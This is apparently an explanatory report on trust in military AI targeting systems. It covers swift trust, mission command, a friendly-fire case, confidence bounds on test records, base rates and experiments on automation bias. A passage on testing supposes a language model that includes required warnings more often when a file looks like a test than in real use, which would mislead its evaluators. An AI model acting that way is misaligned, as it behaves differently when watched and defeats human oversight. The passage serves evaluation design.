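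Soldiers also have to trust people they have only just met. A wounded man lets a medic from another unit cut open his uniform, and a pilot accepts directions from a controller she doesn't know. Organisational researchers call this "swift trust". Before people know each other, they can rely on each other's roles, since somebody trained the medic, tested her and can punish her for negligence. This trust mostly extends only to the duties of the role. The wounded man has good reason to think that the medic can stop the bleeding, but little reason to think that she would lie to a colonel to protect him. Swift trust is also fragile, because people have no past experience of a stranger to weigh against the first odd thing she does.

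### Acting on a commander's intent

In what armies call "mission command," a commander tells her subordinates what she wants to achieve and why, and leaves most of the method to them. Suppose she orders a platoon to take a bridge by dawn so that ambulances can cross the river. The lieutenant finds the bridge mined and the radio dead. Because he knows about the ambulances, he can look for a ford downstream instead of spending the night trying to clear the bridge.

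The commander trusts him with everything she left out of the order. She did not forbid him to shell the village beside the ford to save ten minutes, and no order could list every such prohibition. She has to believe, from what she knows of his judgement and values, that he would see it for himself. He needs to trust her as well. If he expects her to blame him whenever a reasonable decision turns out badly, the safe course for him is to stay at the bridge and wait for instructions. Without this trust, commanders tend to write longer orders and ask for more reports, which takes time that the people at the river may not have.

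Mission command requires more of a commander than leaving subordinates alone. The Iraqi officer without a map had orders to defend the edge of an oil field and was free to decide how. But nobody had given him a plan or the means to carry one out, and he let his men surrender.

### A mistaken order to fire

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 27-hour fight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009, when Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of Rangers, elite American infantry. Twenty hours in, his men had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and smoke from a burning ammunition store was drifting up the ridge. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos trusted them and authorised them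 to fire, but they fired on the wrong location. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

He had all the usual grounds for trust, since he knew his men, they were highly trained, and they shared the danger. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone lied, panicked or was careless. But this was reason to believe that the snipers were honestly reporting what they thought they saw. A report of "enemy movement" contains two claims, that something is moving and that it is the enemy. A good sniper with a good scope is very reliable on the first. The second depends on knowing where one's own side is, and on that ridge skill and honesty could not make up for being wrong about that.

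Because the reports agreed, they probably looked like stronger evidence than they were. Suppose a tired observer on that ridge would mistake Rangers for the enemy one time in five. If two such observers erred independently, both would be wrong only one time in twenty-five. But if the machine gunners had heard the snipers' report, or were looking through the same smoke after the same warning of an approaching enemy, the chance that both were wrong could be close to one in five. Even if the radio intercepts were accurate, they may have helped cause the error by leading everyone to expect the enemy.

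Misidentification of this kind led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, according to CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation. In one area where coalition troops were attacked daily, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons.

Ramos opposes letting a machine decide to fire, but he thinks software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The software would have needed data that contradicted the reports, such as a tracker showing Rangers at that spot. If it had drawn only on the same scopes and intercepts, it might have supported the conclusion everyone else had reached. A person could also have helped by asking the snipers why they thought the figures were enemy, or by asking the other platoons where they were.

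The relationship did nothing to prevent the wounds, but it mattered more after the shooting than before it. Ramos took responsibility for the order at once, which gave his men and his commander some reason to keep trusting his honesty, whatever they now thought of his decision.

### What loyalty can hide

Close bonds help an army only when the group's own standards are good, because soldiers who would die for one another may also protect one another from the army or the law. Wong and colleagues cite Gabriel and Savage, who counted nearly 800 cases in Vietnam of soldiers attacking their own officers, often with grenades, a practice known as "fragging".

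In March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai. Hugh Thompson, an army helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and some of the villagers during the killing, and he reported what he saw. Officers covered up the massacre, and the public did not learn of it until November 1969. Soldiers who kept quiet were in one sense trustworthy, because their comrades could count on them. Loyalty and honesty are next to each other in Sweeney's ranking, but at My Lai they called for opposite actions. A commander who knows only that a platoon is close and speaks well of its sergeant cannot tell whether its members are reliable or hiding something. She also needs evidence from people outside the group, who do not depend on it for their safety.

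### Civilians and the soldiers among them

Civilians in an occupied town have to judge soldiers without this shared history. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2011 that armies cannot win wars against insurgents without these civilians' trust, and that forces made up mostly of autonomous robots could not earn it. In his view, the most important kind of trust involves expecting others to act from good character and to take us into account, whereas robots would only follow rules, sometimes with perverse results. He thought that if engineers ever built robots that could act from good motives, people would begin to care about them and hold them morally responsible, so sending them to die in place of soldiers would no longer prevent deaths that matter.

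Simpson also thought that the absence of risk to soldiers, which makes robots attractive, would count against them. A government that sends its own citizens shows that it is prepared to accept losses to keep its promises, whereas it can abandon machines at any time. This may be right, but a government whose soldiers are not dying also faces less pressure at home to withdraw, so villagers might reasonably expect the robots to stay longer.

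His claim about character is open to a different objection. A villager has little evidence of a foreign soldier's character, and the soldier's good behaviour may depend heavily on his officers and the threat of punishment. One critic compares the case to trusting a regular mechanic, who has a duty to do the job properly whatever his motives. This kind of trust requires much less of the one trusted, and the critic thinks robots might eventually earn it. But a robot cannot yet be held to a duty as a mechanic can, so the villager would be trusting the army that sent it.

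Simpson has doubts about trust, but *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) defends the use of autonomous weapons as morally permissible.

His argument concerns robots that patrol among civilians, but software could damage trust even where people do the patrolling. A speaker in a podcast transcript published by the Department of Defense imagines asking a soldier at a checkpoint why he is there and hearing that a computer told him to be. The soldier is human and shares some of the danger, but he can't give the townspeople a reason for the checkpoint, and if they think it is in the wrong place, he may not know whom to tell.

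## What a test record can show about a targeting algorithm

Soldiers can judge a comrade from a few acts because they assume his mind works much like theirs. Nobody can safely assume this about a targeting algorithm, so testers have to give it many cases with known answers, count its errors, and work out which failure rates are consistent with the results.

### How much a clean record supports

Suppose a system classifies all 300 objects in a test correctly. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a system that occasionally fails can also get through 300 trials without failing. If the trials are independent and the system fails each one with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, and at any higher failure rate it is lower. Statisticians therefore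 call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on this system's failure rate.

The bound for n trials is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular disaster in their own operations, provided they have more than thirty cases. A post on a BMJ blog uses the formula in reverse to show that researchers need 3,000 subjects for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a drug reaction that affects one patient in 1,000. Likewise, a claim that a targeting system fails at most once in 10,000 cases needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

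A single failure raises the number of tests needed to show that a system is reliable. According to the documentation for *reliability*, a software library for engineers, showing 99.9 per cent reliability takes 2,995 tests without a failure, and if any of them fails, that level has not been shown. With one failure, the engineers would need roughly 4,700 tests in total to support the same claim.

The bound of 1 per cent is an upper confidence limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A system with 300 clean trials might never fail, but those trials are weak evidence that it fails less than once in 500 cases, since a system that failed exactly that often would pass all 300 more than half the time. The bound also doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that this system's failure rate is below 1 per cent. Calculating that probability would also require a view, formed before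 the test, of how good such systems usually are.

A clean record also shows little if nobody looked hard for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a trial finds no harm, reviewers ask how thorough its detection methods were, how many patients it included and for how long. Testers on a range know which trucks are decoys, but after a real strike the attackers may never visit the site, and a drone's picture of a collapsed roof does not show who was under it. If an army counts a failure only when someone proves that the dead were civilians, a record of 10,000 strikes without a failure may mainly reflect how few strikes the army investigated.

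### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

A targeting system can miss a fighter or wrongly flag a civilian. But an officer looking at a flagged name mostly wants to know how many of the people on the list are fighters. That depends on the base rate, the share of fighters in the population the system searched.

Take an invented district of 100,000 adults, of whom 2,000 are fighters. A system flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the civilians. Its list therefore contains 1,800 fighters and 9,800 civilians, so only about 16 per cent of the people on it are fighters. Civilians dominate the list because the district has 49 of them for every fighter. The result changes greatly if the system makes fewer mistakes about civilians:

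| Civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters on the list | Civilians on the list | Fighters as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,800 | 9,800 | about 16% |
| 1% | 1,800 | 980 | about 65% |
| 0.2% | 1,800 | 196 | about 90% |

A salesman could honestly call any of these systems "90 per cent accurate", because each catches 90 per cent of the fighters. The worst of them also classifies 90,000 of the 100,000 adults correctly. But an officer may take the phrase to mean that nine out of ten people on the list are fighters, which is true only in the bottom row. The share of adults classified correctly is an especially poor measure here, because a program that flagged nobody would score 98 per cent. The accuracy reported for Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants, is likewise hard to interpret without knowing exactly what was measured.

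A fair trial can produce this misunderstanding even when nobody intends to mislead. Suppose testers assemble the records of 1,000 known fighters and 1,000 known civilians, and the worst system flags 900 of the fighters and 100 of the civilians. It has caught 90 per cent of the fighters and classified 90 per cent of everyone correctly, and 90 per cent of the people it flagged are fighters. When the army uses it in the district, the share of flagged people who are fighters drops to 16 per cent, although the system's error rates are the same as in the trial. In a district where a fifth of the adults were fighters, that share would be about 69 per cent.

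The officer therefore needs to know how often the system wrongly flags civilians and roughly how many fighters live in the district, which is itself an intelligence estimate. If the district has 1,000 fighters instead of 2,000, and the system wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilians, slightly fewer than half the people on its list are fighters. Even a trial on 300 civilians with no mistakes can only support a claim that the rate is 1 per cent or lower, so it can't rule out a list with 980 civilians on it. To support a rate of 0.2 per cent, testers would need about 1,500 civilians and no mistakes. These calculations don't settle how certain an attacker must be before striking anyone on the list.

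People who sorted the same population with the same error rates as the algorithm would produce equally inaccurate lists. But armies rarely ask a person to sort 100,000 strangers. An informer usually names somebody he already has some reason to suspect, so he chooses from a smaller group that probably has a higher share of fighters. Software makes it practical to search everyone, and the share of fighters among the people searched then falls to that of the whole population.

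A second check can help a great deal if it uses different evidence. Suppose an analyst with the same error rates as the worst system reviews its 11,600 names, and her errors are independent of the software's. She would keep 1,620 fighters and 980 civilians, raising the share of fighters from 16 to 62 per cent. If she sees only the file the software compiled, she may repeat many of its mistakes and improve the list much less.

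### When past trials are a poor guide

O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* lists three conditions for using the 3/n bound: independent trials, only two possible outcomes per trial, and a constant probability of failure. War can violate all three, although many of the same difficulties affect what soldiers know about each other.

The probability of failure changes with the surroundings. Wood (2024) points out in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that even a rifle has no single reliability. It may hardly ever jam in a laboratory, jam more often in a swamp, and more often still in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can make a dependable system undependable within an hour. Snow glare can interfere with a camera, and thick foliage can hide a vehicle's heat. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher David Danks says researchers are good at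 building systems that work in particular contexts, but not necessarily at building systems that can tell which context they are in.

People misjudge unfamiliar places too, as the coalition soldiers in Afghanistan did when they mistook girls with sickles for armed men. But a soldier who has just arrived somewhere usually knows the place is unfamiliar and can ask someone who has been there longer. Engineers can have software measure how unusual an image is compared with its training data, but they have to test that measure too.

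An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for conditions in which the system fails. Danks gives the example of self-driving cars whose vision software mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign after someone sticks pieces of tape on it, without breaking into the car's computer. He expects every complex weapon to have such weaknesses and adversaries to try very hard to exploit them. A low failure rate on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform against an enemy. If it misreads one object in 10,000, an enemy who discovers which one can make it fail almost every time. A militia that learns the system uses phone records to pick targets might swap phones with local shopkeepers.

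Decoys and disguises fool people as well as programs. A trick that works on one patrol may fail on the next, because the soldiers are different and may have heard about it. A trick that works on one copy of a program will probably work on every copy until engineers fix the flaw. But the fix can then reach every copy at once, whereas warning every patrol takes time and some soldiers will forget.

After the repair, however, the old test record describes a program that the army no longer uses. If engineers changed only the colours on the screen, nearly all the evidence still applies. If they retrained the model on new images, it may make mistakes that it didn't make before. Repeating 30,000 trials after each update may take too long in a war, but skipping them means deploying a version that nobody has fully tested.

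Duck of Minerva's *Analogies in War* (2016) compares weapons that learn to the US Navy's mine-hunting dolphins. The dolphins work out of sight of their trainers, who rely on certification and continual practice to know what the animals will do. The article argues that traditional legal reviews do not suit a weapon that keeps changing as it learns. British military rules from 2024 require continuous assessment of AI systems throughout their lives, according to Principles into Practice's *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training aid made with the defence ministry's research laboratory. Soldiers change too, and a sergeant may be much less careful after a year of poor sleep. But the people who work with him may notice, and an army's sergeants do not all change at once.

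Errors are not independent when one fault can cause many of them. If 100 analysts each choose one target, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of choosing the wrong building, the expected number of wrong buildings is one, and ten or more would be extremely unlikely. Suppose instead that one program chooses all 100 targets, with a 1 per cent chance that some feature of the town, perhaps the shape of its water tanks, makes it wrong about every building. The expected number is still one, but the only possible results are none and 100.

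Shared faults also make a test record look longer than it is. If testers photograph ten buildings thirty times each, but the program always gives the same answer for the same building, the 300 photographs amount to only ten independent trials. Ten trials without a failure support a failure rate of no more than about 26 per cent, whereas 300 would support one of no more than about 1 per cent. Analysts with the same training or briefing also share mistakes, as Ramos's snipers and machine gunners may have done on the ridge in Khowst. But analysts seldom make identical errors, and in a large group somebody may object.

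The condition that a trial has only two outcomes holds for a classifier, which either recognises a truck correctly or does not, but not for general-purpose models, such as the language models that can summarise an intelligence file. A summary can leave out a doubt, merge two men with the same name, or reach the right conclusion for a bad reason, and testers have to decide which of these count as failures.

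Such a model may also behave differently under test if something distinguishes the trials from real work. Test files might be tidier than real ones, or describe an invented country. Suppose a model includes the necessary warnings in 99 per cent of summaries when a file looks like a test and in 80 per cent when it doesn't. Testers whose files all look like tests would measure 99 per cent, and more of the same trials would only make them more confident in the wrong number. People behave better under inspection too, but their comrades also see them on ordinary days. Testers can similarly observe software in daily use by slipping in cases with known answers or checking a random sample of its output.

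### Roff and Danks's argument

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that these difficulties go deeper than a shortage of trials. They have in mind weapons that recognise changes in context and make plans beyond their immediate goal. This is a narrower class than the Pentagon's definition covers, and their slides describe such weapons as probably belonging to the near future. The argument has five steps:

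1. People can trust ordinary equipment because it behaves predictably.
2. A weapon that adapts and plans will not behave predictably enough in the complex, changing conditions of battle.
3. Soldiers who depend on such a weapon therefore need "thick" trust, based on understanding its values, beliefs and dispositions.
4. The ways in which armed forces now buy weapons, train with them and deploy them do not give soldiers this understanding.
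5. So soldiers currently have no route to trusting such a weapon.

Danks illustrates the loss of predictability with a robot ordered to clear a room of hostile forces. The person giving the order doesn't know how the robot will move through the room or whom it will treat as hostile. Testers could try it in a thousand other rooms, but the results would help predict its behavior only to the extent that the next room was similar.

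In the interview with Increment, Danks explains that it is very hard to know whether a system will do the right thing in a surprising situation without knowing what it prioritises. Suppose an armed drone loses radio contact while following a truck, and the truck then stops beside a clinic. Even if no trial covered this situation, an officer who knew that the drone prioritises avoiding protected buildings over completing its mission could predict that it would break off. The drone would not have to care about the patients for the officer to predict this. For Baier or Hawley, the officer would only be relying on the drone rather than trusting it, though with better information than a hit rate provides.

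Soldiers may find it hard to learn these priorities. Even if the system explains its decisions, the explanations can mislead them. Wood (2024) gives an example in *Explainable AI in the military domain*. Researchers mapped which parts of a picture of a dog an image classifier had used as evidence for different labels. The map for "Siberian husky" looked very much like the map for "flute". An officer shown only the first map might have thought the classifier understood the picture. Wood adds that explanations are no help during an attack if nobody is supervising the weapon.

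Roff and Danks do not think the obstacle is permanent. Besides training the weapon with its unit, they suggest in their slides giving it a specialised handler, as armies do with animals, and changing how armed forces develop and acquire weapons so that everyone involved understands what the weapons do. They think all of these changes may be necessary.

The easiest step to dispute in Roff and Danks's argument is the one from changing conditions to unpredictability. Wood discusses a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can know in advance exactly what it will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels, but the same is true of a soldier sent to explore them. He thinks what matters is whether people can predict what the drone will do if it meets a particular obstacle. This is a fair correction, but it does not fully answer their argument, because nobody can list all the obstacles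 beforehand. Wood accepts that training cannot cover every scenario and that advanced systems will sometimes surprise their users.

He thinks people can manage this through long practice with a particular system, as handlers do with animals. In practical terms, this is close to Roff and Danks's first remedy, but he and they disagree about whether the handler must know why the system acts as it does. Familiarity is enough while new situations resemble old ones. In a situation unlike any of them, the handler needs some idea of why the system is acting as it is, and with software she may have little information about that.

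### Simulation and narrow tasks

Simulation could supply far more trials than any test range. A computer can run a million engagements with varied weather and enemy tactics, and repeat them after each update. If the weapon made no mistakes in those runs, the 3/n bound would put its failure rate in the simulated world below three in a million. But suppose that one real situation in 200 contains something the simulator's builders left out. The million runs provide no evidence about those situations, so they cannot show that the real failure rate is below about one in 200. Engineers would have to reduce the omissions to lower that limit, because more runs of the same simulator would not help.

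Simulation is better at finding faults than at proving that there are none. A program that searches for ways to fool the weapon may discover a weakness before an enemy does. Even if the simulator is imperfect, a failure is informative because engineers can check it in the field.

Another reply is to use autonomous weapons only for narrow tasks. Close-in missile defence systems identify threats mainly by the speed and heading of an approaching object, as Wood notes, and armed forces have used them for decades. Few harmless objects approach a warship the way a missile does, so trial conditions are much like those in use. Roff and Danks could accept this example without giving up their argument, because such a system neither adapts nor plans. The example still shows that a weapon can attack without human action and have a useful test record.

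Commanders could apply the same idea to more capable weapons by limiting where, when and against what they operate. Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that limits set in advance can keep a weapon under meaningful human control even when nobody can intervene after launch. Elsewhere he describes a system that clears an enemy trench during a short period and may not attack anything outside it. Civilians are unlikely to be in the trench, so the base rate of fighters there is close to 100 per cent. However, an enemy soldier in the trench may be wounded or trying to surrender. The law then protects him, but confining the weapon to the trench does not help it recognise his condition or intent.

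The limits also work only if people respect them. An anti-radiation missile typically attacks the strongest source of radio signals in its search area and cannot distinguish military from civilian transmitters. If someone fires it where both are present, it may destroy a civilian one while working as designed. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the user. The missile's test record would have been accurate for a different kind of place from the one where it was fired.

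### What to compare the system with

In *Reliability Standards*, Wood also argues for comparing people using a new system with people using traditional weapons. Critics often ask instead whether a machine can distinguish fighters from civilians as well as a person can, although armies do not use machines without people. A trained marine who cleans the sand out of his rifle may shoot more reliably in a desert than a novice with the same rifle in a laboratory. Similarly, a robotic rifleman needs a roboticist, a computer specialist and someone to load its weapons, and its performance depends partly on them.

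This comparison is better than measuring a machine against an imaginary soldier who never makes mistakes. It is also less favorable to manufacturers than they might expect, because a good laboratory score does not show that the system will improve a tired staff's decisions in a particular war. The most direct test would be to give the same case files to two randomly chosen groups of officers, one with the software and one without, and count each group's errors.

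Such a test has to be large. Suppose officers without the system wrongly approve 4 per cent of targets and officers with it wrongly approve 3 per cent. Researchers would need about 5,300 decisions from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Existing records of human mistakes are not a good substitute. CNA's figure for misidentification in Afghanistan, for example, is a share of civilian casualties and does not show how often soldiers misidentified people when they had to decide.

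Wood's comparison only partly answers Roff and Danks. It can show that an army makes fewer mistakes with a weapon than without it in the conditions tested, which may be a good reason to use it. But a soldier cannot learn from it what the weapon will do in a situation nobody has tested. Commanders still have to choose some way of fighting, though, and the soldiers they would otherwise send may be equally untested in that situation. If commanders demanded proof only for the weapon, they could choose the more dangerous option.

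The comparison must also include the number of strikes. If staff without the system approve 100 strikes and 4 per cent are wrong, they make four mistakes. If the system lets them approve 1,000 strikes and 3 per cent are wrong, they make thirty. The system has lowered the error rate, but people living near the targets are in more danger. The extra strikes might shorten the war and save lives later, but testing the software would not show whether they do.

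## Whether people trust a targeting algorithm too much or too little

Whether targeting software improves a staff's decisions depends on whether officers act on its correct outputs and catch its mistakes. Software that is right about 97 targets in 100 does little good if officers overrule it on most of the 97, and its three mistakes do no harm if officers catch them. Many lawyers and ethicists expect officers to approve nearly everything a machine recommends. Experimental results so far are mixed. In some experiments, people gave up correct answers because a machine gave different ones, while in others soldiers were reluctant to follow a machine's advice or ignored it.

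### What calibrated trust would look like

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Suppose an analyst has formed her own view of a target and then sees that the software disagrees. There are four possible outcomes:

| | She follows the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | The software corrects her mistake | Her mistake stands (counted as algorithm aversion) |
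| The advice is wrong | She gives up a right answer (counted as automation bias) | She catches the software's mistake |

You can tell that a person trusts targeting software too much or too little only over many decisions, by whether she follows it more or less often than its accuracy justifies. A single bad outcome isn't enough evidence. If the software is right 99 times in 100, following it will occasionally lead her into an error, but it may still be the best thing she can do.

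How often she should follow the software also depends on her own accuracy. Suppose that fighters and civilians are equally common among her cases, that she judges 70 per cent of them correctly and the software 90 per cent, and that their errors are independent. In 27 cases out of 100 the software is right and she is wrong, and in 7 the reverse is true. So when they disagree, the software is right about 79 per cent of the time, and she should usually change her mind. If she judged 95 per cent of cases correctly, she should usually keep to her own view.

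An operator can change her mind about who a man is and still not approve killing him. A 79 per cent chance that he is a fighter leaves a 21 per cent chance that he is a civilian, and she may want better evidence before anyone fires. An experimenter who records only whether she approved the strike cannot tell whether she refused because she doubted the software or because she believed it but did not think its answer justified firing.

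The table also has no place for an analyst who agreed with the software from the start. If her first answer and the software's were both "fighter", we can't tell from her final answer whether she would have followed the software against her own judgement. Researchers who want to measure reliance therefore have to record what people thought before they saw the advice.

### Why people follow too readily or too rarely

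People save mental effort where they can, and accepting a finished answer on a screen takes little. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, think that automation bias may come from this habit. They also describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly to protect themselves from guilt. An officer who followed the software can put some of the blame on it and on whoever approved its use, which he could not do if he had chosen the target on his own judgement.

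A good record can make people careless. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review of earlier studies which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose the software is wrong about one name in 200, and an analyst checks thirty names a day. She will find a mistake about once a week, and nearly all her checking will seem wasted. If she stops checking, nothing will visibly go wrong for several days.

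The presentation of an output can hide how uncertain it is. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that platforms which merge several models behind one smooth interface and report in ordinary language encourage uncritical reliance and make errors harder to detect. A sentence such as "the subject is probably a courier" reads like a colleague's judgement, but it may rest on a score that the reader would have questioned. Orders can also cause overreliance. Kahn and colleagues point out that if senior officers write standing procedures that require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, those officers are at fault, even if every operator reasons well.

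Other influences make people reject good advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reviews research suggesting that people distrust a system more after seeing it fail, even when it is normally very reliable. People who are confident in their own ability may unfairly reject automated advice, while those with little confidence may blame themselves for a poor system's mistakes and keep using it. Dobos and colleagues add that a soldier may be more comfortable trusting his eyes than trusting a program he accepts is more accurate, because he has relied on his eyes every day of his life.

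Fear of blame can lead officers to follow or reject targeting software with little regard for its accuracy. They will tend to follow it if their army punishes officers who overrule it and turn out to be wrong, and to reject it if the army punishes those who "let a computer decide".

Over a longer period, reliance may also weaken the skill people need to notice bad advice. Dobos and colleagues discuss this as "moral deskilling", a term from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Judging hard cases takes practice, and someone who has accepted a machine's answers for years may be poorly prepared when it has none. This is plausible, but testing it would take years, and the experiments on targeting last minutes.

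### Giving up a right answer

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of these experiments, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with seven or ten seconds for each. In most of the real rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The adviser was either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the instructions described it either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. The researchers randomised all of this, including whether the advice was correct.

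People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a modest background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject are overconfident about it. But they counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a higher rate could mean that people were gullible or that they were taking good advice.

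In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and this time looked at whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with the 702 civilians in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. They report that civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and cadets in 3.9 per cent. Algorithm aversion was nearly the same in both groups, at 45.1 per cent for civilians and 44.4 per cent for cadets.

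These percentages need care, because of what they are percentages of. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions supplied AI advice, so the civilians should have produced about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice and the cadets about 524. The totals that Kahn and colleagues use are close to this, which suggests that they divided by every such round, including those in which the error in question was impossible. Nobody can follow wrong advice when the advice is right. Since about half the advice was wrong, the rates can be recalculated roughly:

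| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice | about 18% | about 8% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| As a share of rounds with right advice | about 90% | about 89% |

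The recalculated rates for rounds with wrong advice agree with those from a model in the same paper that uses only such rounds. The model gives 18.2 per cent for civilians and 8.3 per cent for cadets, after adjusting for practice scores, sex, age, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The difference between the groups therefore remains, but both went wrong at about twice the headline rates.

The figures for aversion are much less reliable. Cadets were counted as rejecting right advice in 89 per cent of the rounds where they received it, but that count almost certainly includes many who already had the right answer and saw the adviser agree. Otherwise, their first answers must have been wrong at least that often. They had got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, and the real rounds, though harder, can't have been that much harder. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure cannot fully separate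 distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The problem seems larger than that, and the study provides little evidence about how averse either group was.

It is also unclear why the cadets resisted wrong advice better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians got 52 per cent of their practice rounds right, when guessing would get about 50. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, especially one said to be extensively tested, and it seems unfair to call this automation bias. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

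The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar. Deciding how much to believe an "AI algorithm" may well require some knowledge of technology, even though, as Kahn and colleagues reply, recognising an aircraft does not. The cadets were volunteers from a single American course, while the civilians came from nine countries. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the civilians.

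The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing. One would hope that people give more weight to a well-tested adviser, but in this experiment the advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference, which suggests that some of what the study counts as automation bias is a general willingness to take advice.

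Other research has found much heavier reliance. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed people a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to kill. A robot gave its opinion, disagreeing with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decisions in most cases, which substantially reduced their accuracy. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites these experiments as evidence of over-trust in decisions to kill.

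### Holding back from a machine's advice

The study closest to the work of a targeting staff is by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes their two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a replica of a real decision-support system. Their University of Haifa project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, began with the open question of whether participants would defer to AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human intelligence because of AI's limits and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for it.

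Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The difference was greatest when many civilians stood to be harmed, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, but he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

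The comparison partly separates distrust of the machine from caution about striking. If both groups considered the same strikes, a general reluctance to kill would lower approvals in both, so a difference between the groups must be related to the source of the recommendation. The reason for that difference is less clear. Participants may have thought the software less accurate, assumed that a human officer knew things that were not in the summary, or wanted a person who could be questioned if the strike went wrong. The effect of fuller information fits the second explanation well, since people who can see the grounds for a recommendation need to assume less about who made it.

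Fewer approvals of strikes based on the system's information would be algorithm aversion, in the strict sense, only if that information was at least as good as the officers'. A participant who knows nothing about either source's record may reasonably trust a trained officer more. Comparing the sources also cannot rule out that people relied too much on both. Suppose a proposed strike rests on a mistake, and 90 per cent of participants approve it when the information comes from an officer and 80 per cent when it comes from the software. The ten-point gap would look like algorithm aversion, although 80 per cent of participants had accepted the software's mistake. To detect automation bias, researchers have to give people recommendations known to be wrong and count how many they accept.

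Approvals also depended on attitudes unrelated to the software. In *AI for Military Support*, participants who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives, according to a reader's summary of the paper in the comments on Schneier (2026). Random assignment should spread such people evenly between groups. But in a real headquarters they may work together, and an angry staff might approve a machine's targets quickly without having any opinion of the machine.

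Reluctance to accept a machine's targets may not reduce the number of strikes either. Shereshevsky contrasts a traditional process that finds a hundred targets in a year with a system that could generate fifty in a day. If officers approved every target from the traditional process and only half of the system's, they would still approve about ninety times as many from the system over a year.

Dobos and colleagues tested soldiers who could see the person they might shoot. In 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy watched filmed scenes of about twenty seconds each and played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting comrades on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger appeared in each scene, and the trainee could aim a crosshair and click to shoot, or hold fire. Under their rules they could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some strangers carried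 a gun, and others a camera or phone. In some scenes, labels like those of image-recognition software marked the people and objects, correctly or incorrectly.

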